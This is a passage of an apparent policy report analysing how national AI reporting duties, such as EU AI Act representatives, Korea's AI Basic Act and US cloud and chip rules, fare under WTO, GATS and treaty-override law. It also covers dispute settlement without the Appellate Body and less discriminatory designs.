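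Views also differ on when the breach occurs. According to Depietro, the OECD's view is that it occurs when the legislature passes the law, whereas some authors hold that the state must first apply it. At the WTO, a government can usually challenge a law before anyone has applied it if the law requires officials to breach the agreement. The example law does require this, so a complainant would not have to wait for the state to exclude a developer.

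The OECD's nonbinding *Recommendation of the Council concerning Tax Treaty Override* (1989) asked members to consult each other promptly about such problems and to avoid laws intended to clearly contradict their treaties. That same year, Congress strengthened section 6038A, which critics regarded as a possible override.

### How national courts resolve the conflict

*The Domestic Law Perspective* (Vogel, 2021) attributes the differences between countries to how much parliament takes part in making treaties. In Britain, the government concludes treaties, and they change domestic law only when Parliament implements them. Parliament can later amend the laws it has enacted. In the United States, the Senate approves treaties but the House of Representatives has no vote. In much of continental Europe, parliament approves a treaty in advance, and the treaty then applies domestically without another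 law.

| Legal system | Rank of a treaty at home | Which rule courts apply in a conflict | Can a developer rely on WTO law in court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Equal to a federal statute, if self-executing | The later one, but federal law always prevails over WTO agreements | No |
| EU | Above ordinary EU legislation | The treaty, if the claimant may rely on it | Rarely |
| Germany | Usually equal to a federal statute | The later one | Rarely, as elsewhere in the EU |
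| South Korea | Equal to a statute | Usually the later or more specific one | Generally not |
| Britain | None until Parliament implements it | The statute | No |

#### The United States

When a treaty and a federal statute conflict, American courts apply the more recent one. This *later-in-time rule* covers only *self-executing* treaties, which courts can apply without an implementing statute. The Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* points out that other treaties still bind the United States internationally, even if Congress never passes the law needed to carry them out.

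The leading case is *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). In 1882, New York merchants imported sugar from what is now the Dominican Republic and paid $21,936 in duties under protest. An 1867 treaty promised that Dominican goods would pay no more than similar goods from other countries, and Hawaiian sugar entered duty-free. The US Supreme Court held that the promise did not cover a benefit Hawaii had obtained in return for concessions. The merchants would have lost anyway, because Congress had passed the tariff law after the treaty. The courts could offer no redress, so if the Dominican Republic objected, it had to complain to the American government.

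Before applying this rule, courts try to avoid the conflict. In the *Charming Betsy* case of 1804, the Supreme Court said that courts should never read a statute as violating international law if any other reading is possible. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the American federal courts, describes two later cases that show when courts can and cannot avoid a conflict this way. A treaty of 1880 let Chinese labourers already in the United States leave and return. An 1884 statute accepted only a return certificate as proof of this right, but one labourer, Chew Heong, had left before certificates existed. The Supreme Court read the statute as not applying to him. Congress then passed a law that cancelled all the certificates and expressly rejected the treaty, and the court enforced it in 1889.

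A court could help a foreign AI developer in the same limited way. If a law required notice before training began, a court could interpret it to excuse a developer whose training run was already under way when the law took effect. But it could not use interpretation to remove an explicit exemption for domestic developers.

In theory, a later treaty can also override an older statute, but according to the Federal Judicial Center, the Supreme Court has allowed this only once, in 1933, when the government asked for it. *The Dubious Constitutional Origins of Treaty Overrides* argues that when Congress has not been clear, an earlier treaty should prevail over a general statute because the treaty is more specific. That argument suits tax treaties, which make exceptions to a general income tax. It is less persuasive here, because a statute on reporting by AI developers is at least as specific as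 a treaty on trade in services.

Congress gave the WTO agreements an even weaker position. Section 102 of the implementing act, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Uruguay Round Agreements Act of 1994*, denies effect to any WTO provision that is inconsistent with "any law of the United States", whether that law came before or after the agreements. *Relationship of the Agreement to United States and State law*, in the U.S. Code, uses the same formula for the trade agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic. A WTO ruling against the United States also does not change U.S. law until Congress or an agency acts on it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005).

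Under another part of the U.S. Code, only the United States may sue or defend itself in court on the basis of the WTO agreements. This also protects state laws. In 1924, the Supreme Court used a treaty with Japan to strike down a Seattle ordinance that denied pawnbroker licences to non-citizens. But a Chinese or Canadian developer could not use the GATS in this way against a Californian reporting law, however discriminatory.

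#### The European Union

Under Article 216 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and member states. They rank above ordinary EU legislation, including the AI Act. But this higher rank is of little use to a developer unless the agreement has *direct effect*, meaning that a person can rely on it in court.

In the airline emissions case, American airlines could rely on parts of the EU's aviation agreement with the United States, although they lost on the substance. In *Portugal v Council* (1999), however, the Court of Justice held that it would not normally review EU laws against the WTO agreements. One reason was that the agreements leave governments room to negotiate over a breach, for instance by offering compensation. Another was that the EU's main trading partners did not let their own courts enforce WTO law, so allowing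 such review would have bound the EU more tightly than its partners.

The court allows narrow exceptions when an EU law was meant to carry out a particular WTO obligation or expressly refers to specific WTO provisions. Neither exception would probably help a challenge to an ordinary AI reporting duty. In 2008 the court also refused damages to companies hurt by American retaliation, even though the WTO had already ruled against the EU law that provoked it. Many newer EU trade agreements explicitly rule out direct effect.

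#### Germany

The German override case concerned a couple taxed on wages the husband had earned in Turkey in 2004. A 1985 treaty excluded such wages from German tax, but a 2003 statute allowed the exclusion only if the taxpayer proved that Turkey had taxed the wages or waived its right to. The couple had no such proof, so the tax office taxed the wages in full. The statute thus required information and withdrew a treaty benefit from taxpayers who did not supply it, much like a reporting duty that a developer must meet to keep its customers.

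The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015) upheld a statute without deciding whether it contradicted the treaty at issue. The German constitution gives most treaties the rank of a federal statute, so a later statute can displace them. The court reasoned that in a democracy one parliament may not bind the next, and that the German parliament cannot withdraw from a treaty by itself. France and Luxembourg generally place treaties above statutes.

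Vogel takes the opposite view, arguing that a parliament that approved a treaty made a commitment and remains the same institution after an election. Justice König, dissenting, proposed a compromise that would weigh the statute's purpose and urgency against its effect on individuals and the possibility of ending the treaty lawfully. Germany ended its treaty with Turkey from the end of 2010 and negotiated a new one. König's test would count against the example law, because the legislature could avoid the conflict by requiring domestic developers to report too.

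The ruling matters mostly for treaties that Germany concludes itself, such as tax treaties. Germany could not use the ruling to avoid its obligations under a trade agreement that binds it as part of EU law.

#### South Korea

Article 6 of South Korea's constitution gives treaties the same effect as domestic laws. In 2005, in a case between public bodies, the Supreme Court relied on the GATT to strike down a provincial ordinance that favoured local produce for school meals. In 2009, however, the court held that a private company could not rely directly on a WTO agreement to challenge Korean antidumping duties. It would probably also not let a foreign developer rely directly on the GATS to challenge a national AI law.

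### Testing a claim of override

A company or government that alleges an override has to answer four questions:

1. Do the law and the treaty really conflict, or can officials comply with both?
2. Did the legislature intend to depart from the treaty?
3. Does an exception or a reservation remove the conflict?
4. Who may raise the conflict, and where?

The example law requires reports from foreign developers and exempts domestic ones, so it conflicts with national treatment wherever the state has promised that treatment for computer services. If the law only allowed the regulator to request reports from foreign developers, the regulator could comply with the treaty by using another power to request the same reports from domestic developers.

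The legislature's intention matters mainly in national courts, which cannot read a statute narrowly to avoid a conflict if the legislature clearly meant to depart from the treaty. Under international law, the conflict is a breach whether or not it was intended. A government that discovers an accidental conflict has good reason to correct it quietly before anyone complains.

States can avoid a conflict by writing an exception into the treaty when they make it. Germany's new tax treaty with Turkey, like most of its recent ones, contains a clause that lets domestic law override it, according to PwC's *Treaty override constitutional*. A state can achieve something similar for AI by writing a condition into its GATS schedule or listing its law among the exempt measures in a new trade agreement. After the treaty takes effect, it normally needs the other parties' consent to do this. The general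 exceptions would probably not justify the example law, for the same reasons that the defence of the American petrol rules failed.

Whether a strong claim is of any use often depends on who can bring it. An excluded developer has the strongest interest in a case, but in most countries it cannot bring one under WTO law. It has to persuade its home government to bring it, and that government may be pursuing other aims with the regulating state or may want similar reports from foreign developers itself.

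### A WTO case without an Appellate Body

Suppose the state with the example law has listed computer services in its GATS commitments and bars two developers, one Canadian and one American, for not filing reports. Canada could start a WTO case by requesting consultations. If consultations failed, it could normally ask for a panel after 60 days, and the panel would probably take a year or more. If the panel found a breach, it would recommend that the state bring its law into line with the GATS, but it could not strike the law down or award money for lost sales.

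The state would then have a reasonable period to comply, with 15 months as a guideline. It could abolish the duty, or keep it and make domestic developers report too. If it kept the duty, the Canadian developer would still have to file the reports it had refused to file, despite having won.

The state could first appeal the panel's ruling. The Appellate Body has no members, so an appeal leaves the ruling without legal force. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". Lester, in *Ending the WTO Dispute Settlement Crisis*, writes that losing governments have done this with most panel reports, which makes WTO obligations extremely difficult to enforce. The United States caused this problem and has also benefited from it. According to Kanth's *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (2026), the United States appealed a ruling against some of its clean energy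 tax credits in February 2026, on the same day that it again blocked new appointments.

There was little sign of a solution in 2026. On 23 June the United States blocked a request from 130 members to fill the Appellate Body's vacancies for the 98th time (Kanth 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). Appointments need consensus, so one objection at each meeting is enough to block them. The appointment in April of Brazil's envoy to chair the WTO's dispute settlement meetings had raised hopes for reform talks (Kanth 2026, *Brazil takes helm at DSB as US maintains Appellate Body blockage*). But the block is not limited to one president, since the Biden administration also kept it in place and wanted to reconsider appeals as part of wider reform (Howse, *Unappealable but not Unappealing*).

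WTO panels still work, and governments still win cases and sometimes get results. But dispute settlement has become partly voluntary, because a ruling's force depends on whether the losing government chooses to appeal.

#### The interim appeal arrangement

Some WTO members have given up that choice among themselves. The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, set up in 2020, lets a losing member appeal to a small group of arbitrators, whose award is binding. Participants include the EU, China, Japan, Canada and Britain, but not the United States.

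The arrangement's first award, in 2022, went against Colombia over its antidumping duties on frozen fries from three EU countries. SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US* reports that Colombia later told the WTO it had removed the elements found to be inconsistent, though WTO members were still monitoring the matter. This single case about frozen fries does not show how a government would respond to a ruling on a security-sensitive AI law.

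In the example, Canada could get a final ruling if the regulating state had also joined the arrangement. The United States could not use it on behalf of the American developer, even though the two companies had the same complaint. Some free trade agreements also provide panels whose rulings nobody can appeal. Canada might prefer such a panel if it had one of these agreements with the regulating state.

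#### Authorised retaliation

If the state did not comply after a final ruling, Canada could ask the WTO for permission to withdraw trade benefits of equal value. Arbitrators set the amount if the two sides disagree. Canada should first withdraw benefits for services in the same sector, but if that would be impracticable or ineffective, it could turn to goods. A state with no large AI industry might sell few computer services to Canada, so tariffs on its food or clothing would be a more realistic threat.

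Retaliation of this kind remains possible without the Appellate Body if the loser does not appeal. SUFE reports that members authorised the EU to retaliate against the United States over American duties on olives, in a dispute where the United States had not appealed the panel's ruling. But retaliatory tariffs would also raise prices for Canadian customers, and the revenue would go to the Canadian treasury, not to the developer.

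### Investor-state arbitration

The developer could bring a claim without its government if it had a local investment and a treaty that allowed investor claims. An arbitration tribunal, usually with three members, one chosen by each side, would hear the case. Unlike a WTO panel, the tribunal can award damages for past losses. Under widely accepted conventions, the developer could then enforce an award against the state's commercial property in many countries.

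Investor arbitration is slow, and the conditions for starting it vary by treaty. Under the ordinary USMCA procedure, an investor must first go to the host state's courts and either get a final decision or wait 30 months. It must also begin arbitration within four years of learning of the breach and the loss. The Korea–US agreement does not require a local lawsuit first, but gives the investor only three years.

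In the example, an American developer with a sales subsidiary would have to show how much profit the subsidiary lost because of the unlawful exemption. This would be hard, because the state could argue that even if it had treated everyone equally, the developer would still have had to file and would still have lost its customers by refusing. The developer would have a stronger claim if it had filed and could show a cost that its domestic competitor avoided, but that loss would probably be too small to justify years of arbitration. In either case, a tribunal could not order the legislature to repeal the law.

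### Countermeasures and other responses

General international law lets an injured state respond to a breach with a *countermeasure*, an act that would otherwise be unlawful. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, a countermeasure must be proportionate, aim to make the other state comply, and be reversible as far as possible. The injured state must first demand compliance. It must also stop the countermeasure if a court or tribunal that can bind both sides is dealing with the dispute, unless the other state fails to use that procedure in good faith.

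WTO members have largely given up the right to retaliate on their own authority in trade disputes, because Article 23 of the WTO's dispute settlement rules requires them to use WTO procedures and get permission first. The EU decided in 2021 that it may retaliate anyway if it has won before a panel and the other side appeals to the WTO's Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases, without agreeing to interim arbitration. It argues that a state should not be able to block the procedure and then invoke it as protection. This is fair, but the EU is then enforcing a ruling that never became binding, based on its own view of the case.

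A home government can also respond without breaching any obligation. It can stop giving help that it never promised, such as sharing its own tests of a model or asking a developer to answer the foreign regulator. Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act like this *retorsion*. It could particularly harm a state that enacted the example law, because that state cannot inspect foreign developers itself. The United Nations (2020) similarly says of tax that other countries may have no interest in concluding treaties with a state that ignores its existing ones.

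### Section 301

The American developer can also petition the US Trade Representative to investigate a foreign practice under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, or the office can begin an investigation itself. The office must request consultations with the foreign government and take public comments. It normally has to decide within 12 months, though cases under trade agreements can take longer.

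The statute generally requires the office to act if a foreign law violates a trade agreement. If the law is instead "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce, the office may choose to act. A law can be unreasonable even if it breaches no treaty. When the office acts, it can impose tariffs on the country's goods or restrict its services, including those unrelated to AI. The measures expire after four years unless an American industry that benefits from them asks for an extension.

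The office could easily call the example law discriminatory, since its text applies only to foreigners. Extending the duty to domestic developers would remove that argument and most of the WTO case, but the office could still call the law unreasonable if it fell mainly on American companies. A state can therefore face retaliation under Section 301 even for a law that complies with its treaties.

Using Section 301 in this way can breach WTO rules. In December 1999 a panel accepted the statute only because the United States had committed not to declare a WTO violation before the WTO's procedures had finished. That commitment has less practical force now. The USTR's *2026 Trade Policy Agenda and 2025 Annual Report* (2026) devotes about 22 pages to Section 301 and about three to defending American interests at the WTO and under free trade agreements, a crude but suggestive measure of the office's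 priorities. If the regulating state challenged the resulting tariffs and won before a panel, the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case, and keep the tariffs in place.

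## The treaty tests applied to AI reporting duties

No WTO panel or investment tribunal has ruled on an AI reporting duty, and legal scholars have paid more attention to bans on AI systems. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) examines how the AI Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, might conflict with WTO rules. *The Legality of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act under GATS Rules* (Fang) also uses the bans as a test case. In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine (2024) considers the whole Act difficult to evaluate under the WTO agreements because they do not suit the new technology. Trade associations and think tanks have made more specific claims about reporting duties, usually on behalf of the companies that have to report.

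The results in this table are therefore inferences from older rulings on cigarettes, petrol, meat and gas, and a tribunal could disagree with them.

| Duty | Who bears the extra burden | Main treaty problem | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU representative | Developers outside the EU | National treatment | Mostly defensible as an aid to enforcement |
| EU computing threshold | Mainly foreign developers at present | Discrimination in effect | No breach on present evidence |
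| Korean representative | Large developers with no Korean office | Ban on compulsory local offices | Compatible if an outside agent can do the job |
| US cloud proposal | Foreign customers of American providers | National treatment of foreign-owned companies | Depends on the security exception |
| US label for Chinese models | Chinese developers, through their American users | Most-favoured-nation treatment | Breach likely if the developer sells the service itself |

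### The EU's local representative

Only developers outside the EU have to appoint a representative, so the rule treats foreign developers differently in law. If the EU's GATS commitments cover AI services supplied from abroad, a panel would ask whether this difference leaves foreign developers worse off. In the cigarette case, an extra requirement for imports alone was a strong sign that imports were worse off.

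The EU could answer that the rule makes up for the lack of a local establishment. A developer in Paris already has an address, directors and property within the regulator's reach, and it pays for all of them. A developer in San Francisco that hires a representative in Dublin pays for only a small part of that presence. Since the Appellate Body does not accept regulatory reasons at this stage, the EU would have to present this as an argument about costs and competition.

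The argument is convincing for the representative's role as a contact point, but less so for the duty to tell the AI Office about suspected breaches, which no French developer has to hire anyone to perform. The GATS footnote on the natural disadvantages of being foreign doesn't help the argument, because this disadvantage comes from the Act rather than from distance.

If a panel found a breach, the EU would still have a much better defence than the state with the example law. The AI Act's main duties apply to European and foreign developers alike, so a formality imposed only on foreign developers could qualify under Article XIV if it is necessary to enforce those duties. The example law's requirements do not enforce any duty that also applies to domestic developers.

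The complaining government would probably propose a lighter alternative, such as an electronic address where the developer agrees to receive legal demands. The EU could reply that a developer can ignore an email more easily than a demand served on its agent. But an outside agent cannot make the developer comply, so the practical difference may be small. The petrol case would also count against the EU if the developer's home government had offered to deliver the EU's demands and the Commission had never taken up the offer.

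The draft EU cybersecurity certification scheme goes further than the AI Act. It would require a local presence and, according to the American research centre ICLE, would effectively set a quota of zero for foreign suppliers, contrary to the GATS duties on market access and national treatment. A developer can meet the AI Act's rule by signing a contract with an agent, and any number of developers may do so.

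The EU could remove most of the remaining risk by requiring European developers to name an officer with the same duties to check documents and report suspected breaches. This would cost the developers a little and give the AI Office another source of information about them.

### The EU's computing threshold

The threshold of 10^25 operations applies to every developer, but most of those above it are foreign. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, an ITIF commentary (Nagrath, 2026), cites data from the research group Epoch AI on 12 developers whose models have probably crossed it. Seven are American and only one is European. Nagrath argues that American companies will bear a disproportionate share of the Act's compliance costs.

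To judge whether a threshold that covers 11 foreign developers and one European developer is lopsided, a complainant also needs to know how many of each fall below it. If 50 foreign and 5 European developers compete for European customers, the stricter duties apply to 22% of the foreign developers and 20% of the European ones, which is hardly evidence of bias. If 11 foreign and 20 European developers compete, the same threshold covers every foreign developer and 5% of the European ones.

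Nagrath's own figures point towards the more even case. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 American foundation models (general models on which others build products), 14 Chinese ones and 3 European ones. American companies account for about 70% of these models but 58% of the developers above the threshold. European companies account for about 5% of the models and 8% of the developers. The comparison is crude because it sets models against developers and ignores whether they sell in Europe, but it does not support the claim that the threshold singles out Americans.

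Better percentages would still not show which developers compete with each other. The most useful comparison is between developers that want the same customers but are on opposite sides of the threshold. Suppose a bank in Milan is choosing between an American model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations and a European one trained with 8 × 10^24. If the two do the same work, the threshold gives the European developer an advantage, because only the American one has to notify the Commission, assess systemic risks and report incidents. A complainant would have to show that such pairs are common and that the developers just below the threshold are mostly European. If they are mostly American or Chinese, the rule favours small developers over large ones, whatever their origin.

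Such pairs may be hard to find. According to Nagrath, American chatbots have more than 95% of chatbot traffic in Europe, so few European rivals appear to have gained from the rule. Nagrath also argues that Chinese developers face no comparable burden because their chatbots have 0.03% of the traffic. But a developer above the threshold has to send the same notice however many customers it has. If anything, the burden per customer is greater for a Chinese developer with few European customers.

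Nagrath's complaint about fines is stronger. The maximum fine depends on a company's worldwide turnover, including turnover from products unrelated to AI. Microsoft's revenue in its 2025 financial year was $281.7 billion, while its AI business was on course for about $13 billion a year. A 3% fine, the maximum for breaking the duties on general-purpose models, would be about $8.5 billion, or roughly two-thirds of that AI revenue. The maximum for a developer that sells only models would be 3% of its AI revenue.

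This formula penalises diversified companies, including any European conglomerate that trained a large model. Foreign developers could still argue that in practice the conglomerates are all American. But the formula sets only the maximum fine for a breach, and the Commission can set a lower one. A pattern of heavier fines for American developers than for European ones that had committed similar breaches would be much better evidence.

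If the threshold did discriminate in effect, the EU would have to defend computing power as a measure of danger. Korea faces criticism on the same point. CCIA, an American trade association, objects in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Regarding Foreign Trade Barriers* (2025) that Korea's law uses computing power instead of assessing what models can do, and warns that this may conflict with WTO rules and the Korea–US agreement. A test of capabilities would be more accurate, but nobody can run one until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate computing power before training. That justifies using computing power to decide who must give notice of a training run, but it is a weaker reason for using it to decide which finished models need incident reports.

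An American complaint might do better in Korea than in Europe. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, so it may cover no Korean developer, and Korea has large technology companies that could benefit. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, reports that Naver had an estimated 63% of the Korean search market in 2025 and Google 30%. Search is a different service from frontier model access, but a complainant could at least name a strong local competitor.

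### Korea's domestic representative

The main problem for Korea's rule is Article 12.5 of the Korea–US agreement, which bans compulsory local offices. The ban, reproduced in the International Trade Administration's *Cross-Border Trade in Services* (2023), extends to "any form of enterprise". CCIA argues that Korea's requirement to have a representative could be a disguised local-presence requirement.

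In the same filing, CCIA takes a more moderate view of agents under Korea's online shopping law. It accepts that an agent who only exchanges information would comply with Article 12.5. But the law requires the agent to resolve consumers' disputes and automatically gives the job to any Korean subsidiary the company has. CCIA considers this equivalent to requiring an establishment, since the company would have to hire staff in Korea for a service it prefers to run from abroad.

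IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation* describes the AI representative as responsible for safety reports, confirming whether a system counts as high-impact, and making sure that high-impact systems comply with the law. A law firm in Seoul could submit a report or ask the ministry to classify a system, but it could not make sure that a model in California was safe unless the developer gave it engineers and access to the model.

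Who is liable for violations also matters. CCIA says the agent is, but according to the legal publisher Chambers, Korean law treats the agent's violations as those of the foreign company. Chambers's reading helps Korea's case, because an agent that is not liable itself needs little money or staff.

Korea might also argue, though weakly, that appointing an agent is not a condition for serving customers. *Korea's New AI Law*, by Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano, lists the failure to appoint one among the breaches that carry Korea's small fine, so a developer could in theory pay the fine and keep serving customers. But a duty that the law attaches to serving customers is a condition in the ordinary sense, and the ministry can do more than fine.

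Korea's better argument is that the Act lets a developer have either an office in Korea or an agent, so no developer has to open an office. Article 12.5 therefore probably permits the rule as long as the ministry lets the agent be an outside firm that passes on reports and questions. If the ministry expected the agent to supervise the model, the agent would start to resemble a branch of the developer.

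If the rule breached Article 12.5, Korea could not rely on its list of exempt older measures, because the AI Basic Act is too new. Korea would have to show that AI services fall within a sector where it reserved the right to adopt new restrictions.

The agreement's separate national treatment duty is less of a problem, because an American developer with an office in Seoul is exempt, just as a Korean company is. The EU's rule depends on where the developer is established, and the AI Act has no similar exemption for developers that open a European office.

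Analysts disagree about the thresholds that trigger the Korean duty. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar no bite* argues that they shield all but the largest global companies from a burdensome requirement. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) proposes removing the revenue and user thresholds and basing closer oversight on the designation of particular AI systems. That change would spare large companies with harmless products but could bring in small foreign companies with sensitive ones. It would do little for Korea's legal position, because the duty would still apply only to foreign companies.

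The United States could object even if the rule complies with Article 12.5. In the joint fact sheet of November 2025, Korea promised that American companies would not face "unnecessary barriers" in its digital rules, according to the trade group ACT. The promise mentions network fees and online platforms, not AI, but an American negotiator could easily call the requirement to appoint an agent an unnecessary barrier. Park writes that Korean officials have carefully considered the views of large American technology companies, partly because of the alliance and possible trade disputes.

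### American reports on foreign customers

The US cloud proposal would require American providers to file the reports, and a trade treaty does not protect a company from its own government. The proposal would disadvantage the foreign developer, because the Department of Commerce would learn about its training plans but not those of an American competitor.

That is hard to turn into a claim under the GATS, because the GATS protects foreign suppliers and a developer that rents machines is a customer. The developer would have to show that it also sells AI services in the United States and needs the machines to produce them. The Korea–US agreement makes this easier, because its services chapter expressly covers measures affecting the purchase or use of a service. A Korean developer that trained on American machines and sold the model to Americans could argue that the reports put it at a disadvantage.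 If it sold the model only in Korea, it would supply nothing to the United States and have no claim as a supplier.

A foreign-owned company in the United States would have a simpler case. Because the proposal considers who owns a customer, a provider would have to report a large training run by a Korean-owned laboratory in Boston, but not an identical run by an American-owned laboratory next door. Investment treaties protect local companies like the Korean-owned laboratory. The information clause probably would not excuse the difference, since the department wants the reports for security, not statistics.

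The outcome then depends on which security exception applies. Under the Korea–US agreement, the laboratory's claim would fail once the United States invoked the exception, because the tribunal would have to accept that it applied. Under the GATS, the proposal's breadth would seriously weaken the US defense, because the proposal covers customers from Japan and Norway as well as China, and the United States could not plausibly claim an emergency in its relations with all of them.

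The department took a narrower approach in a rule on renting out AI chips, which came into force on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in countries under American arms embargoes, including China. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre won't supply information about its customers, the government presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A data centre in a friendly country therefore has to disclose information about its customers to get the chips, even though no regulator has asked it for that information directly.

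Limiting the rule to named countries makes a security defence easier, but the US arms embargo on China would not be enough by itself. It has been in place since 1989 and looks more like a settled policy than an emergency. The United States would need evidence of a more recent crisis, or of a direct link between the rented chips and Chinese military supplies.

Under another part of the same rule, the company subject to reporting is the one with the advantage. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Malaysia and four other countries because of the risk that they will end up in China, but it exempts recipients with headquarters in the United States, subject to a reporting requirement. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can thus get its chips without a licence, while a Malaysian-owned one has to apply for one. Comparing only the reporting duties would wrongly suggest that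 the rule is harder on the American company.

### Labels for Chinese models

The plan to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models resembles the cigarette case, in which local shops did the paperwork and imports lost customers. Because American officials want disclosure to discourage the use of Chinese models, they could hardly argue that it would leave competition unchanged. Chinese models compete with American ones. For example, the delivery company DoorDash uses Moonshot's Kimi for some internal tasks, according to *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

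A company that used a French or Canadian model would have nothing to disclose, so China could complain about most-favoured-nation treatment whatever the United States has promised on computer services. The telecoms analyst Xiang Ligang told Global Times that the label would expose companies to political and public pressure that overrides commercial considerations. Xiang's criticism is political, but a Chinese lawyer could make almost the same argument about conditions of competition.

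However, many American companies use Chinese models without buying anything from China. Airbnb told Reuters, in a statement the Hindustan Times printed, that the few Chinese models it uses are all open-source and run only through approved American providers. An American hosting company then supplies the service, and Alibaba may earn nothing. China would have to argue that the downloaded weights are themselves a Chinese service or product. Its case would be much easier to make for a model that Alibaba hosted and charged for.

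If a panel treated the weights as goods, the ruling on meat labels would become relevant. The United States would need to explain why customers should learn that a model is Chinese but not that it is French or American, and it would presumably cite security.

The security argument is weaker for a company like Airbnb, which says its providers keep its data and operations separate and protected. A hidden flaw in the model could still do harm, but a notice on a website would not remove the flaw. The remaining worry, that American companies will come to depend on Chinese AI, would probably not count as an emergency in international relations.

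A neutral reporting duty would require companies to list every model they use in important services, with its country of origin. This would give customers more information and end the open discrimination, but it would also cost more and reveal each company's suppliers to competitors. It would not suit officials whose main aim is to embarrass companies that use Chinese models.

### Designs that cause less conflict

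A government can get much of the same information without singling out foreigners, but it has to give something up in return.

| Design | Treaty advantage | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal duties for domestic developers | Removes discrimination in law | Domestic paperwork; one office holds every developer's secrets |
| Acceptance of home-state reports | Reduces the extra burden on foreigners | Gaps, delays and little power to check |
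| Mutual recognition | Gives both states' developers the same benefit | Slow to negotiate; depends on the partner's standards |
| Exchange between governments | Needs no separate report from the developer | More people see the secrets; the home state can hold things back |

**Applying the same duties to domestic developers** is the simplest change and solves most of the problems with the example law. With a high threshold, small companies avoid the cost. But in a country with its own frontier developer, the regulator will hold the training plans of competing companies. It needs strict rules on access, because a leak could help a domestic developer at a foreign one's expense, or the reverse. Equal duties also don't help the regulator check a report from abroad.

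**Acceptance of home-state reports.** A developer that has already reported an incident to its home government could send a copy of that report instead of filling in another form. Article 12.9 of the Korea–US agreement allows each country to recognise requirements met elsewhere, whether by agreement or on its own initiative. The article concerns criteria for authorising, licensing or certifying suppliers, so it fits a reporting duty best when a developer must file reports in order to sell. A country that recognises some foreign reports on its own initiative must also give the other country a fair chance to show that its reports are just as good. The GATS has similar rules.

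A copy of a report filed with the home state contains only what that state asked for. A Californian report might omit a near miss that the receiving government would want to know about, and the developer might have removed details to protect its secrets. The receiving government could accept the copy and require a short supplement on local effects, such as which of its residents or agencies the incident affected. It would still depend on the home state to check the rest of the report.

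Few home states are likely to be ready. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Developers from the other countries would have no equivalent report to copy, so they would have to complete the full form. They might complain that developers from the recognised countries had an advantage.

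Two governments could agree to mutual recognition, so that a developer supervised properly in one country need not report separately to the other. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) argues that deliberate overlap between countries' rules would help trade and stop companies from shopping around for the most lenient regulator. Without a common minimum standard, however, mutual recognition could encourage such shopping, because a developer could choose the more lenient of the two countries and be accepted in both.

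Agreeing on a standard takes time. The roadmap for governments proposed by Faveri and colleagues schedules verification systems for the third and fourth years and cross-border integration for the fourth and fifth. Courts can also end recognition after it is granted. In 2015 and 2020, the EU's Court of Justice struck down two arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because American surveillance law did not protect Europeans well enough. An agreement on AI reports should therefore state what developers must file if it ends, so that neither government suddenly loses its information.

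The developer's home state could collect the reports and pass them to other governments, as tax authorities already do with information about taxpayers. It is also better placed to check them, since it can send inspectors to the developer's offices. But it may not want to tell other countries about the failures of an important domestic company, or about an AI capability that its intelligence services find useful.

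Exchanging reports also increases the number of people who see them. An incident report may describe an unrepaired weakness, and a report on a training run can reveal when a developer plans to release its next model. One solution is to send every affected government a brief alert and leave the technical details with the home regulator, which would answer questions. The receiving government would then have to trust a summary, but it could keep the right to ask the developer directly if the home state did not answer within, say, ten days.

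Governments would need new agreements for most of this. Free trade and digital economy agreements would be an obvious place for such a channel, but according to Sekine, the EU does not promote AI governance in its own. The World Internet Conference's report calls for coordinated incident reporting and verification. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent as well as British and French researchers, but they contributed as individuals, and the report does not commit any company or government to share anything.

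An exchange also requires the home government to have the information. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal in June 2026, no US federal law required the company to report it, so the US government might have had nothing to pass on to Australia.

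## Research on whether perceived violations reduce later cooperation

Aaronson warns that AI rules favouring local firms could reduce trust among nations. This matters most to a state that needs a developer's home government to check or pass on reports. Research on other treaties supports a narrower version of the warning. People trust a state less after it breaks a promise, especially if it is a rival, but their distrust is weaker when the next promise is about a less similar subject. The evidence on how governments and companies respond is more mixed, and none of it concerns AI.

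### How a breach could affect cooperation

Suppose Canada believes that the example law breaks a promise to treat Canadian developers equally. Under *direct reciprocity*, Canada would withdraw the same kind of cooperation, perhaps by passing a similar law against the other state's developers. It could also retaliate in another area, for example with a tariff on clothing.

*Reputation* works through states that the law did not harm. Japan, for example, might conclude that the state that passed it does not keep its promises, and ask for more in return at the next negotiation. *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (Downs and Jones, 2002) separates this effect from reciprocity because the two call for different policies. Publicising breaches strengthens the reputational incentive to comply, but it adds little if states comply only because they fear a response from the victim, who already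 knows about the breach.

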